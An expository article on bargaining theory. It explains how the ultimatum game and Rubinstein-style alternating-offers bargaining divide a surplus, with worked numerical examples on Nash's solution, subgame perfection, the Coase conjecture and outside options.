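# Ultimatum and alternating-offers bargaining: how the protocol divides the surplus

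## Surplus, bargaining rules and credible threats

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory and economics that studies people who can all gain from an agreement but disagree about which one to make. Its two standard models are the ultimatum game and alternating-offers bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one party makes a single offer, the other accepts or refuses it, and bargaining ends. In alternating-offers bargaining, whoever refuses an offer makes the next one. Economists use both models to study prices, wages and contracts, but the two lead to very different divisions of the gains.

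A seller owns an object that is worth nothing to her and 100 to a buyer, and neither has anyone else to trade with. At a price of 40, she gains 40 and he gains 60; at 70, she gains 70 and he gains 30. Both prefer trading at any price between 0 and 100 to not trading, so this preference alone doesn't determine the price.

### Why economists blamed "bargaining ability"

For a long time the usual answer was that nothing in economics settles it. In 1881 Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics*, gave the classic argument, using Robinson Crusoe and Friday as the two parties to a contract of wages for labour. Some contracts are wasteful, in the sense that both men would agree to change them. Set those aside, and what remains is a line of contracts along which any change that helps one man hurts the other. Edgeworth called it the contract curve. Once the two are on it, neither will consent to move in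 the direction the other wants, and mutual consent was the only force in the theory. His conclusion was that "contract without competition is indeterminate". (With perfect competition, where each trader can drop a partner and deal with any number of others, he held that the contract is fully determinate.)

When a single object is sold for money, every price from 0 to 100 lies on this line. Edgeworth suggested that when the parties are deadlocked, an arbitrator should choose the contract with the greatest total utility. This rule does not single out a price if the seller and the buyer each value money at its face amount, because their gains add up to 100 at every price.

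Edgeworth expected that, without an arbitrator, the outcome would depend on concealment and haggling. He quoted the economist William Stanley Jevons, who described the buyer's art as finding out the seller's lowest price while hiding his own highest one. Later writers called all of this "bargaining ability". According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), economists tended for years to agree that any solution would have to rest on this vague notion, and even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, suggested that psychological traits outside the model would decide the outcome. But nobody had a measure of ability apart from the price it was meant to explain. If one seller got 70 and another got 40, the only evidence that the first was more able was the higher price.

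The consensus had at least one important exception, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen, who had already proposed a theory that picks out one settlement. Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, reports that John Harsanyi translated this theory into modern utility terms and showed that it leads to the same outcome as John Nash's 1950 theory.

### The terms of the problem

The surplus is the parties' total gain from agreeing. Here it is 100, the buyer's value minus the seller's cost of 0. If the object had cost her 30 to give up, the surplus would be 70. The price divides the surplus without changing its size. Formulas are simpler with the surplus scaled to 1, so a price of 40 becomes a share x = 0.4 for the seller and 1 − x = 0.6 for the buyer.

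The protocol is the set of rules for who may propose, when, and what follows a rejection. If the seller asks for 60 and the buyer has to answer, the seller is the proposer and the buyer is the responder. If the protocol lets the buyer refuse and offer 45, they swap roles.

The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a gain of 1 received one round later. With δ = 0.9, a gain of 100 in the next round is worth 90 now, and a gain of 60 two rounds away is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 60 = 48.6. A more patient player has a δ closer to 1. In a theory of this kind, delay must make an agreement less valuable. The economist John Cross remarked in 1969 that if the date of an agreement did not matter, it would not matter whether the parties ever agreed.

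Finally, complete information means that both players know that the object is worth 0 to her and 100 to him, how patient each of them is, and what the protocol allows. Each also knows that the other knows all of this. The assumption is strong and removes what Jevons thought bargaining was about, because the buyer cannot pretend that the object is worth only 50 to him.

### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, removed differences in bargaining ability by assuming two highly rational bargainers with equal skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. He set out conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet and proved that only one outcome meets them all, without describing any offers or refusals.

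The outcome depends on two things. One is the set of utility pairs that the players can reach by agreeing, where a player's utility is a numerical scale for preferences, including preferences between gambles. The other is the pair of disagreement payoffs, which are what the players get if there is no agreement. The conditions are these:

- Efficiency: the players do not settle on an outcome if another one would make both of them better off.
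- Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both get the same utility. Nash read this as equality of bargaining skill.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the players would choose some outcome from a large set, they still choose it when other outcomes in the set become unavailable.
- Scale invariance: the units in which one measures a player's utility make no difference. Nash built this into his definition of utility and did not list it separately.

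The only outcome that satisfies them is the one that maximises the product of the players' gains over their disagreement payoffs,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement payoffs.

To prove this, we can set the disagreement payoffs to zero and choose the units of utility so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No reachable point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, some point on the straight line between it and (1, 1), which players can reach by gambling between the two outcomes, would have a product above 1. So the whole set fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the players and has one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. On that square, efficiency and symmetry leave only (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, (1, 1) is also the choice from the original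 set.

If the seller and the buyer both value money at face amount and get nothing without a deal, the product of their gains at price p is p × (100 − p). This product is 2,400 at a price of 40 and reaches its maximum of 2,500 at a price of 50. Nash noted that when money can change hands and serves as the measure of utility, each bargainer gets the same money profit.

Suppose that if talks broke down for good, the seller would still get 20, say as scrap value, and the buyer would get nothing. The product becomes (p − 20) × (100 − p), and the best price is 60. The seller already has 20 without the buyer, so the surplus is 80, and each of them gains 40 from it. In general the price is d₁ + (100 − d₁ − d₂)/2, where player 1 is the seller and d₁ and d₂ are the players' disagreement payoffs. "Disagreement payoff" here means a payoff after final breakdown. Nash's model has no time in it, so it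 does not distinguish this payoff from what the players get while they are still bargaining. When bargaining takes time, the two can differ, which raises the question of which one belongs in the formula.

In this theory, attitude to risk takes the place of bargaining ability, as Binmore and colleagues point out. Suppose the disagreement payoffs are again zero and the buyer is so averse to risk that a certain 25 is as good to him as a coin toss between 100 and nothing. The square root of his gain is a utility function that fits. The product is then p × √(100 − p), which is largest at a price of about 67. The buyer pays about 17 more than he would if he were neutral to risk, because both players know that he is more afraid of ending up with nothing.

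This is a clean answer, but the formula includes no offers, so it cannot show whether it matters who makes them. Finding out requires writing down the moves and studying them as a game. *Bargaining and markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) sets out this approach most fully. It covers two developments of the 1980s, models of bargaining that treat time explicitly and the use of such models to study decentralised markets. The book is free to read on Osborne's website with the publisher's permission.

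### Any split can be a Nash equilibrium

A player's strategy specifies an action for every situation in which they might have to act. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own. Nash equilibrium differs from the Nash bargaining solution, and by itself it leaves the division of the surplus as indeterminate as Edgeworth found it.

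In the ultimatum game with the seller as proposer, suppose that the buyer plans to accept any price up to 30 and refuse anything higher, and that the seller plans to ask for 30. Asking for more would get her nothing, because he would refuse, and asking for less would get her less. He gains 70 by accepting and nothing by refusing. Neither can do better by changing plans alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same argument works for any other price between 0 and 100. There is also an equilibrium without a sale, in which he plans to refuse every price and she asks for 100.

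Alternating offers do not narrow down the price either. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray 2006) gives a construction that works for any division. Both players always propose the same price, say 30, whatever has happened before. The seller accepts 30 or more, and the buyer accepts 30 or less. If she opens by asking for 30, he accepts. If she asks for more, he refuses, and the best she can get later is 30 after a delay, worth 27 to her with δ = 0.9. If he refuses 30, he never gets a lower price, and the delay reduces his 70 to 63. Neither player therefore gains by deviating.

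### Threats that nobody would carry out

Both constructions rest on a threat to refuse. The buyer gets the object for 30 because the seller believes that he would turn down 31. But if she ignores the threat in the ultimatum game and asks for 60, he can accept and gain 40, or refuse and gain nothing. If he cares only about his own gain, he accepts, so his threat is not credible, and a seller who understands this has no reason to stop at 30.

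Nash equilibrium allows non-credible threats because it requires only that neither player can gain by changing their own plan while the other's stays fixed. If she asks for 30, he never faces a price of 60, so a foolish plan for responding to 60 doesn't reduce his payoff.

The game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed the remedy. A subgame is everything that remains of a game from a given point onward, when both players know what has happened up to then. In the ultimatum game, a subgame starts after each price the seller could name. Strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium if they are best replies to each other in every subgame, including those the players never reach. The buyer's plan to refuse 60 is not a best reply in the subgame that starts when the seller asks for 60.

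Ray's alternating-offers strategies fail the same test, though by less. Suppose the seller asks for 35 instead of 30. The buyer plans to refuse, propose 30 in the next round and gain 70, which is worth 63 today. Accepting 35 gives him 65 today, so he should accept. If she asks for 45, however, accepting gives him only 55, so he does better to refuse, given how both plan to continue. He can credibly refuse 45 because he makes the next offer, whereas a responder in the ultimatum game gets nothing by refusing.

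This result depends heavily on the assumption that players cannot bind themselves. If the seller could commit to taking no less than 60, the buyer could do no better than settle for 40, and since she might have committed to any other figure, the split would again be undetermined. Binmore and colleagues set this possibility aside, following Thomas Schelling, who doubted how often people can make such commitments. A bargainer may call an offer final, but the other side can treat that as bluster unless carrying it out would be in the bargainer's interest. This seems right for most haggling, but less clearly so for someone who bargains through an agent with fixed instructions or has a reputation to keep up with other customers. In those cases the commitment is another move and should be included in the protocol.

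Once empty threats are ruled out, each protocol leaves only one possible division. In the ultimatum game, the proposer gets the entire surplus of 100, whether the proposer is the seller or the buyer. Under alternating offers between two equally patient players, Ray gives the proposer's share as 1/(1 + δ) and the responder's as δ/(1 + δ). The proposer and responder get about 52.6 and 47.4 at δ = 0.9, and about 50.3 and 49.7 at δ = 0.99. Both shares approach 50 as the wait between offers shrinks to zero.

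## The ultimatum game: why the proposer takes everything

Backward induction starts with the last decision in a game and works back to the first. With the seller as proposer, the last decision is the buyer's reply to a price p. Below 100 he gains 100 − p by accepting and nothing by refusing, so he accepts. Above 100 he refuses. At exactly 100 he gets nothing either way, so subgame perfection allows him to plan to buy at any price up to and including 100, or only at prices below 100.

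If the buyer would accept 100, the seller's best price is 100 and she gets the entire surplus. If he would reject 100, she has no best price, because asking for 100 gets her nothing and for every price below 100 there is a better one halfway between it and 100. This can't be an equilibrium, which requires her price to be a best reply to his plan. The same problem arises if he would accept 100 only some of the time, because she would do better by lowering the price slightly, and a smaller reduction would always be better still. So in the only equilibrium, she asks for 100 and he accepts. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, gives this proof for two people splitting a sum of money.

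The buyer accepts a deal that is worth nothing to him, although he has no reason to prefer it to refusing. A seller who worried that he might refuse could ask for 99.99, which would give him a reason to accept and cost her almost nothing.

The oddity disappears if prices come in whole cents. A buyer who refuses 100 still accepts 99.99, which is now a best price, so there is a second equilibrium in which he gains one cent. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, describe another route to the same bound. A responder's plan that refuses a positive amount never earns him more than an otherwise identical plan that accepts it, and sometimes earns him less. Once we eliminate plans that refuse positive amounts, the proposer has no reason to offer more than the smallest positive amount. A smallest coin can matter more under alternating offers. Binmore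 and colleagues note that if a dollar divides only into cents and both players have a δ above 0.99, any division can be a subgame perfect outcome.

If the seller could get 20 for the object as scrap and the buyer made the only offer, the buyer would offer 20 and gain the whole surplus of 80.

The proof relies on three premises, but not on skill, patience or attitudes to risk. The first is that the responder cares only about his own money. A buyer who would rather lose 10 than watch the seller take 90 will refuse a price of 90, as many responders in experiments do, and the induction then starts from a different last step. The second is that the proposer knows the responder's value, so she can set the price at the most he will pay. The third is that only the proposer makes offers. Osborne attributes the lopsided result to this premise and remarks that under some circumstances a counteroffer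 makes the outcome less one-sided.

The game's name suggests that the offer must also be final. When the seller knows the buyer's value, it need not be.

### Offers without end

Suppose the seller can offer a new price after every refusal, without limit, and the buyer can only accept or refuse. It seems the buyer could now hold out for a better price.

Let M be the most that the buyer gets in any subgame perfect equilibrium of this game, with the surplus scaled to 1. If he refuses today, tomorrow's game is identical to today's, so refusing is worth at most δM to him. He therefore accepts any offer that leaves him more than δM. The seller never leaves him more than δM, because she could offer slightly less and he would still accept. So whether he accepts today or waits, he gets at most δM, and M ≤ δM. Since δ is less than 1, M must be zero.

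Suppose the buyer could hope for at most 50. With δ = 0.9, waiting for 50 is worth 45 today, so he accepts anything above 45 and the seller need not offer more. The most he can hope for is then 45, so waiting is worth only 40.5. Repeating this argument reduces the most he can hope for to zero, so the seller asks for 100 immediately and the buyer accepts.

Only the buyer's discount factor appears in this argument, so the seller can be far less patient than the buyer and still take everything. If the buyer were perfectly patient, the inequality would reduce to M ≤ M, which rules nothing out. He could refuse every price above 30 indefinitely without losing anything by waiting, and a price of 30 would then be an equilibrium. The buyer must therefore be somewhat impatient, but any amount of impatience is enough. In *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, Gul, Sonnenschein and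 Wilson (1985) prove a more general version with many buyers: a seller who makes all the offers never charges less than the lowest value any buyer places on the good.

The seller's power comes from her exclusive right to propose. Binmore and colleagues left such models out of their survey because giving one side all the bargaining power fits awkwardly with what people usually mean by bargaining.

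### One price for a buyer whose value is private

Now only the buyer knows his value v, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The seller still has a cost of 0 and makes one final offer.

He accepts a price p if his value is above it, which has probability 1 − p. Her expected gain is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. Buyers with values above 1/2 buy and gain v − 1/2, which averages 1/8 over all buyers. Buyers with values below 1/2 do not buy, so the gains from trading with them, which also average 1/8 over all buyers, are lost. The three amounts add up to 1/2, the average surplus. Under the same rules as before, the proposer therefore gets only half of the surplus, and a quarter of it is lost.

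Private information alone does not cause the loss, since every buyer would buy at a price of 0. The seller charges more, giving up some sales to earn more on the others. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere point out in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2000) that when both sides know for certain that there are gains from trade, a single price between the seller's highest possible cost and the buyer's lowest possible value secures all of them. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if the seller's cost is also private and may exceed the buyer's value, no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can achieve every worthwhile trade. When cost and value are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best procedure leads to a trade only if the gain exceeds 1/4, and it captures 84 per cent of the possible gains.

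### Why a second offer costs the seller money

When values are private, it does matter whether an offer is final. Suppose the buyer's value is either 100 or 40, with equal probability. With one final offer, the seller can ask for 40 and sell for certain, or ask for 100 and sell half the time. Asking for 100 is better because it earns her 50 on average.

If the seller can make a second and last offer one round later, with δ = 0.9, it cannot be an equilibrium for every high-value buyer to accept 100 in the first round. If they all did, the seller would infer from a refusal that the buyer's value was 40, and she would cut the price to 40. A high-value buyer who foresaw the cut would refuse 100 and wait to gain 60, worth 54 today. This undermines any hope the seller might have of still earning 50 by asking for 100 twice.

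Imagine 60 such sales, 30 to buyers of each kind. The seller will keep her price at 100 in the second round only if enough high-value buyers remain. If 10 of them buy in the first round, 20 remain alongside the 30 low-value buyers. Asking these 50 buyers for either 100 or 40 then brings in 2,000, so she is just willing to stay at 100. If more than 10 had bought, she would have cut the price. Her total is 10 × 100 now plus 0.9 × 2,000 later, or 2,800, which is about 46.7 per sale. No other opening price does better. If she opens at 46, for example, all the high-value buyers accept, since waiting for 40 is worth no more to them, but she earns only 41 per sale.

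The extra offer costs her about 3.3. When she knew his value, an unlimited number of extra offers cost her nothing.

The seller does even worse when there is no last round. Gul and colleagues work out an example in which half the buyers have a value of 3, half have a value of 1, and δ is 1/2. On the only equilibrium path, the price is 2, then 1. The same method applied to values of 100 and 40 with δ = 0.9 gives an opening price of 46, then 40. The highest opening price that anybody would accept is 51.4, but only 10 of the 30 high-value buyers would accept it. The seller would earn 2,314 over the 60 sales by opening at 51.4, against 2,460 by opening at 46.

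For any δ in this example, the opening price is 100 − 60δ and the seller's expected gain is 50 − 10δ. If future gains are worthless to everyone (δ = 0), the game reduces to the ultimatum game and she earns 50. As δ approaches 1, her expected gain falls toward 40, which she could earn by treating every buyer as a low-value one. The high-value buyer gains 60δ, compared with nothing from a final offer.

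### The Coase conjecture

Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good has trouble keeping its price high. Wolitzky (2024), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, illustrates this with Coase's example of the US government selling federal land. After selling at the monopoly price to the buyers who valued the land most, the government would be tempted to cut the price for the rest. Buyers would expect the cut and wait, so the government's later offers would in effect compete with its first. The Coase conjecture is that, as the time between offers shrinks to nothing, the opening price falls to the lowest buyer value, or to cost if some values are below cost, and everyone buys almost at once.

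Selling land to many buyers and haggling with one buyer are nearly the same problem. A crowd in which half the people value the good at 100 corresponds to a single buyer who values it at 100 with probability one half. Gul and colleagues show that the two problems match exactly if nobody in the crowd reacts to what any one member does.

Joel Sobel and Ichiro Takahashi found an explicit solution in 1983 for values uniform between 0 and 1. Wolitzky's version of the opening price simplifies to s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − δ), and the seller's expected gain is half that price. At δ = 0 the price is 1/2 and the gain is 1/4, as with a single offer. The price and gain fall to about 0.24 and 0.12 at δ = 0.9, and to about 0.09 and 0.045 at δ = 0.99.

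Wolitzky also argues informally that this should hold with other distributions. Let the lowest value be zero, let the seller make an offer every Δ units of time, and suppose she still expects a sizeable profit π from the remaining buyers. If Δ is tiny, even a short stretch of time contains many rounds, so in some of them hardly anyone buys. In one of those rounds, she could charge the next round's price now and bring every later price forward by one round. She would then collect π one round earlier, which is worth about πrΔ, where r is the interest rate. The few people who would have bought at the skipped price would pay only slightly less, because nobody buys today if tomorrow's price is much lower. Her loss on those few sales is smaller than her gain, so she would always want to hurry unless π were already close to zero. And if buyers expect a price near zero within moments, none of them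 will pay much now.

The theorems depend on whether the lowest possible value lies strictly above the seller's cost, as it does in the example with 100 and 40. Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole (1985), in *Infinite-horizon models of bargaining with one-sided incomplete information*, studied a seller who makes every offer to one buyer with a private value. They found that when the buyer's lowest possible value exceeds the seller's cost, the equilibrium is unique, and after a finite number of refusals she charges that lowest value and sells. Their proof assumed that the distribution of values was smooth. Gul and colleagues required only that values not change too abruptly near the bottom of the range, and showed that, apart from coincidental cases, there is a single path of falling prices. Under these conditions, the Coase conjecture holds for every equilibrium.

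If values run all the way down to cost, as in the uniform example, the seller never reaches a price at which she is sure to sell, so there is no last round to reason backwards from. There can then be many equilibria. Gul and colleagues argue that this is the relevant case, since in most markets some people value the good at less than it costs to make. They prove the conjecture for this case in stationary equilibria, where a buyer's response to a new lowest price does not depend on earlier prices. The opening price approaches zero as δ approaches 1.

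The conjecture relies heavily on the restriction to stationary play. Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere showed in 1989 that without it, and under a mild condition on the distribution, a patient seller can earn almost any profit between zero and the full monopoly profit, which is 1/4 in the uniform case. In their equilibria she lowers the price very slowly. If she ever cut it faster, buyers would expect it to fall quickly to the bottom and would refuse to pay more than a tiny amount, so she keeps to the slow path. Binmore and colleagues, writing about alternating offers, call the restriction to stationary play hard to justify, because it requires a player to go on expecting an even split from someone who has demanded 60:40 every time. That objection seems to apply here too. So the conjecture is well supported when the lowest value clearly exceeds cost, but is more of an assumption about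 buyers' expectations when it doesn't.

In all these models, only the seller makes offers. This is partly for convenience, since a buyer who knows his own value reveals something about it with every offer, and the number of equilibria multiplies. The restriction may be harmless. If the buyer can also make offers but can avoid making serious ones without arousing suspicion, he should still do as well as in the one-sided game. Ausubel and Deneckere worked out a formal version of this argument in 1992. The outcome is almost the reverse of the ultimatum game, because the buyer gets the best terms he could hope for, whoever can propose, and the seller has no way to make an offer final. Visible commitments could make one final, and so can outside options.

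### How outside options restore the high price

Suppose that after refusing any offer, the buyer can leave for good and gain 5 elsewhere, whatever his value. Wolitzky reports a result, published by Simon Board and Marek Pycia in 2014, that this option hurts the buyer, although it would be expected to strengthen him. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges the monopoly price at once, and buyers either accept it or leave.

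Suppose some buyers refuse a price and wait. The seller has no reason to leave the lowest-value buyer among them more than the 5 he could get elsewhere, because she knows that nobody with a lower value is still there. But 5 next round is worse than 5 now, so he would rather leave than wait. The same reasoning then applies to the next-lowest buyer, and so on until nobody waits. The seller never has a reason to cut her price, because every buyer who refuses it leaves.

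A buyer who values the good at 100 will now pay up to 95, and one who values it at 40 will pay up to 35. The seller asks for 95 and expects to earn 47.5, compared with 41 when the buyer had no outside option and δ was 0.9. The high-value buyer's gain falls from 54 to 5.

Francesco Nava and Pasquale Schiraldi (2019) instead treat the outside option as a second, inferior good that the buyer can choose, and on that reading the outcome is an instance of a more general Coase conjecture. The outcome also depends on the seller knowing what the option is worth. In Chang's model, the buyer's value and outside option are both private, and the two sides sometimes agree only after a delay, even when outside options arrive very quickly.

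The seller may also have an outside option. In *Incomplete Information Bargaining with Outside Opportunities*, Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole (1987) let her drop a buyer after any refusal and switch to a new one from an endless supply, all with private values from the same distribution. If switching is free, there is an equilibrium in which she names one price to each buyer and moves on if he refuses. Her threat to move on is credible because a new buyer is a better prospect than one who has just refused. This is the price she would choose if she could commit to it in advance. With values uniform between 0 and 100 and δ = 0.9, the price is about 76 and she expects to earn about 58, whereas with a single buyer she opens at 24 and expects 12. As the time between offers shrinks, she takes nearly all the surplus.

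This is the only stationary equilibrium when the lowest value is close enough to her cost, at least if her prospects worsen with each refusal. When the lowest value is higher, there can be another, in which she charges that value and never switches. Both can exist for the same parameters, since each buyer's willingness to pay depends on whether he thinks she will walk away, and whether she walks away depends on what she expects the next buyer to pay. If switching takes time, she may also haggle, opening high and offering the same buyer a lower price when he refuses before she moves on.

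## Alternating offers: why the split comes close to equal

When the seller makes every offer, a buyer who refuses gets only another offer from her. If he can make the next offer himself, the value of that turn limits the price he will accept today. According to Binmore and colleagues, the Swedish economist Ingolf Ståhl was the first to study alternating offers, in work published from 1967 onward. A 1974 notice of his book *Bargaining Theory* (1972) in the Danish economics journal *Nationaløkonomisk Tidsskrift* lists three applications: the exchange of shares in a merger, the division of a market between two companies, and the effect of taxes on wage talks.

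### A fixed number of rounds

Ståhl worked backwards from a known last round. Suppose the seller opens, both players have a discount factor of δ = 0.9, and both get nothing if the last offer is rejected.

With one round, this is the ultimatum game, and the seller asks for 100. With two rounds, the buyer makes the last offer. If he refuses her opening price, he will offer her 0 and gain 100, which is worth 90 to him today. He accepts her price only if it leaves him at least 90, so she can ask for at most 10. With three rounds, she makes both the first and last offers. If the buyer refuses her opening price, he opens a two-round game and can keep only 10, which is worth 9 to him today, so she asks for 91.

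Every extra round repeats this step. Let s(n) be the opening proposer's share when n rounds remain. A responder who refuses becomes the opening proposer with n − 1 rounds left and expects s(n − 1), which is worth δs(n − 1) now. The proposer leaves the responder exactly that much, so

s(n) = 1 − δs(n − 1), with s(1) = 1.

| Rounds | Who makes the last offer | Seller's share when she opens (δ = 0.9) |
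|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seller | 1 |
| 2 | Buyer | 0.10 |
| 3 | Seller | 0.91 |
| 4 | Buyer | 0.18 |
| 5 | Seller | 0.84 |
| 10 | Buyer | 0.34 |
| 11 | Seller | 0.69 |
| 50 | Buyer | 0.524 |
| 51 | Seller | 0.529 |
| No limit | Nobody | 0.526 |

A refusal in round 1 would shrink the surplus from 100 to 90, and a refusal in round 2 would shrink it from 90 to 81. The proposer in each round can keep the amount that a refusal would destroy, because the responder can't get it by refusing. In the three-round game, the seller therefore gets 10 from round 1 and the buyer gets 9 from round 2. A refusal in round 3 would destroy all of the remaining 81, so the seller gets that too, for a total of 91. With more rounds, the players take turns getting smaller and smaller amounts, and the last proposer gets the remainder.

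### The last word and the order of limits

Short games can divide the surplus very unequally when the players are patient. Each round of delay then destroys little of the surplus, so most of it remains in the final round, where one player makes an ultimatum. With ten rounds and δ = 0.9, a seller who makes the first offer gets 34% of the surplus and the buyer, who makes the last offer, gets 66%. With δ = 0.99, the seller gets only about 5%. Greater patience on both sides here helps only the player who makes the last offer.

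Substituting the rule into itself gives the formula

s(n) = (1 − (−δ)ⁿ)/(1 + δ).

If we fix the number of rounds and let δ rise to 1, (−δ)ⁿ approaches 1 when n is even and −1 when n is odd. The opener's share then goes to 0 or 1 respectively, so the last proposer gets everything in both cases. If we instead fix δ and let the number of rounds grow, δⁿ vanishes and the opener's share goes to 1/(1 + δ), which approaches a half as δ then rises to 1. So for very patient players with very many rounds, the prediction can be anything from an equal split to the last proposer getting everything, depending on how large the number of rounds is relative to how close δ is to 1. With δ = 0.9, it takes 38 rounds to bring the opener within 1 of the limiting price, which is about 52.6. With δ = 0.99, that takes 390 rounds.

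Suppose the players must finish by a certain date, instead of within a set number of rounds, and the interval between offers is very short. Let D be the fraction of the surplus that would survive a wait until that date. The formula then gives the last proposer (1 + D)/2, which is everything that would survive the wait plus half of what the wait would destroy. If waiting would destroy half the surplus, the last proposer gets 75. If it would destroy nine-tenths, the last proposer gets 55. A distant deadline therefore matters little only if the players would lose most of the surplus by waiting for it.

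### Removing the deadline

Backward induction needs a last round to start from. As Binmore and colleagues describe it, Ståhl dealt with endless bargaining by assuming that preferences change over time, so that at some "critical period" one player would rather yield than continue, whatever might happen afterwards. That period in effect serves as a last round. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) instead assumed that the players feel the same way about delay at every date, and proved that a single division still results without a last round.

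Let the seller have discount factor δ₁ and the buyer δ₂. With no deadline, the game that starts whenever she proposes is always the same game, and so is the game that starts whenever he does. Suppose that she keeps x whenever she proposes and he keeps y whenever he proposes. A proposer has no reason to leave the responder more than it takes to get an acceptance, and that is the value of refusing and proposing next:

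1 − x = δ₂y (the buyer is indifferent between accepting and refusing),

1 − y = δ₁x (the seller is indifferent between accepting and refusing).

The second condition gives y = 1 − δ₁x. Putting this into the first gives x = 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁x), so

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂) and y = (1 − δ₁)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

When δ₁ = δ₂ = δ, these shares reduce to the ones given earlier, 1/(1 + δ) for the proposer and δ/(1 + δ) for the responder. The shares in the fixed-deadline game approach the same values as the number of rounds grows.

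If the seller is more patient, with δ₁ = 0.95 against the buyer's δ₂ = 0.90, her share is 0.10/(1 − 0.855), or about 0.69, so she opens at a price of 69.0 and he accepts. She gets more than twice what he gets, although the gap between their discount factors is small, because he loses 10 per cent a round by waiting and she loses only 5. If he opened, he would offer 65.5.

At these prices, the two players would lose the same amount by waiting. If the buyer waited a round to collect his 34.5, he would lose a tenth of it, or 3.45. If the seller waited a round to collect her 69.0, she would lose a twentieth of it, which is also 3.45. The gap between the two prices, 69.0 and 65.5, is the same amount. These equalities hold for any pair of discount factors, since both indifference conditions can be rearranged to show that the loss from one round's delay equals x + y − 1. A player who loses a larger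 fraction by waiting therefore gets a smaller share.

We still have to check that these plans form a subgame perfect equilibrium. Battigalli (2023), in *Bargaining with Alternating Offers*, finds the solution informally from the two-round game and then uses the one-deviation principle. Under this principle, in a game with discounting, it is enough to check that no player can gain by departing from the plan once and then returning to it. Departures far enough in the future are worth almost nothing, so a profitable series of departures would have to include a last one worth making on its own.

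In the example, if the seller asks for more than 69.0, the buyer refuses and she gets 65.5 a round later, worth 62.2 today. If she asks for less than 69.0, he accepts and she gets only what she asked for. If he refuses 69.0, he gets 34.5 next round, worth 31.0 today, which is the same as he gets by accepting. The same checks work when he proposes. At every point, the buyer would want to carry out his threat to refuse a higher price.

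### Why no other split survives

The argument so far assumed that each player behaves the same way in every round. Rubinstein's theorem rules out other equilibria in which they do not. His proof is long because it covers a wide class of preferences, and Rasmusen (2001), in notes on Rubinstein's article, points out that simpler proofs are enough for the cases economists mostly use. Shaked and Sutton (1984) gave the best-known one in *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, where they needed it for a firm that can switch between rival workers.

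The idea is to ask how good and how bad an equilibrium could possibly be for each player. Let M₁ and m₁ be the highest and lowest payoffs that the seller gets in any subgame perfect equilibrium of the game in which she proposes first. Let M₂ and m₂ be the buyer's highest and lowest payoffs when he proposes first. (Strictly, these are upper and lower limits, since we don't know in advance that any equilibrium reaches them.)

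1. Suppose the seller proposes. If the buyer refuses, he can hope for at most M₂ next round, worth δ₂M₂ today, so he accepts any offer that leaves him more than that. She can therefore be sure of getting as close as she likes to 1 − δ₂M₂, which means that m₁ ≥ 1 − δ₂M₂.

2. Suppose the buyer proposes. If the seller refuses, she gets at least m₁ next round, worth δ₁m₁ today, so she accepts nothing less. If they agree at once, he gets at most 1 − δ₁m₁. If they don't, she still gets at least m₁ from the next round on, so he gets at most 1 − m₁ then, and this is worth even less to him today. Either way, M₂ ≤ 1 − δ₁m₁.

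3. Putting the bound on M₂ into the inequality for m₁ gives m₁ ≥ 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁m₁). Solving for m₁, we get m₁ ≥ (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

4. Steps 1 and 2 also hold with the players exchanged, so that m₂ ≥ 1 − δ₁M₁ and M₁ ≤ 1 − δ₂m₂. Together these give M₁ ≤ (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

When the seller makes the first offer, she therefore gets at least x in her worst equilibrium and at most x in her best, so she gets exactly x in every equilibrium. By the same argument, the buyer gets y in every equilibrium when he makes the first offer.

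Agreement must also be immediate. If the buyer refused her opening offer, he would get y in the next round and she would get at most 1 − y, which equals δ₁x. That is worth δ₁²x to her today, less than the x she gets in every equilibrium. So the strategies are unique as well as the payoffs, and the players behave the same way in every round, although the proof did not assume this.

The table of fixed deadlines shows how the proof works in numbers. Suppose both players have δ = 0.9 and we know only that nobody can get more than 1. Since M₂ is at most 1, step 1 gives m₁ ≥ 0.10. Step 2 then gives M₂ ≤ 0.91, and repeating step 1 gives m₁ ≥ 0.18. From above, the upper bound on the seller's payoff falls from 1 to 0.91 and then to 0.84. The lower bounds, 0.10 and 0.18, are her shares in the games with two and four rounds, and the upper bounds, 1, 0.91 and 0.84, are her shares in the games with one,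 three and five rounds. Her share in the endless game must lie between what she would get if the buyer made the last offer and what she would get if she made it, and the gap between the two closes as the last offer moves further away.

Ken Binmore turned this into a general method in 1985. He ended the game after a fixed number of rounds, worked out which payoffs were possible, and then increased the number of rounds. Binmore and colleagues report that the method works even if the players' attitudes to delay change over time. Whenever the game without a deadline has a unique outcome, the outcomes of the games with a deadline converge to it as the number of rounds grows.

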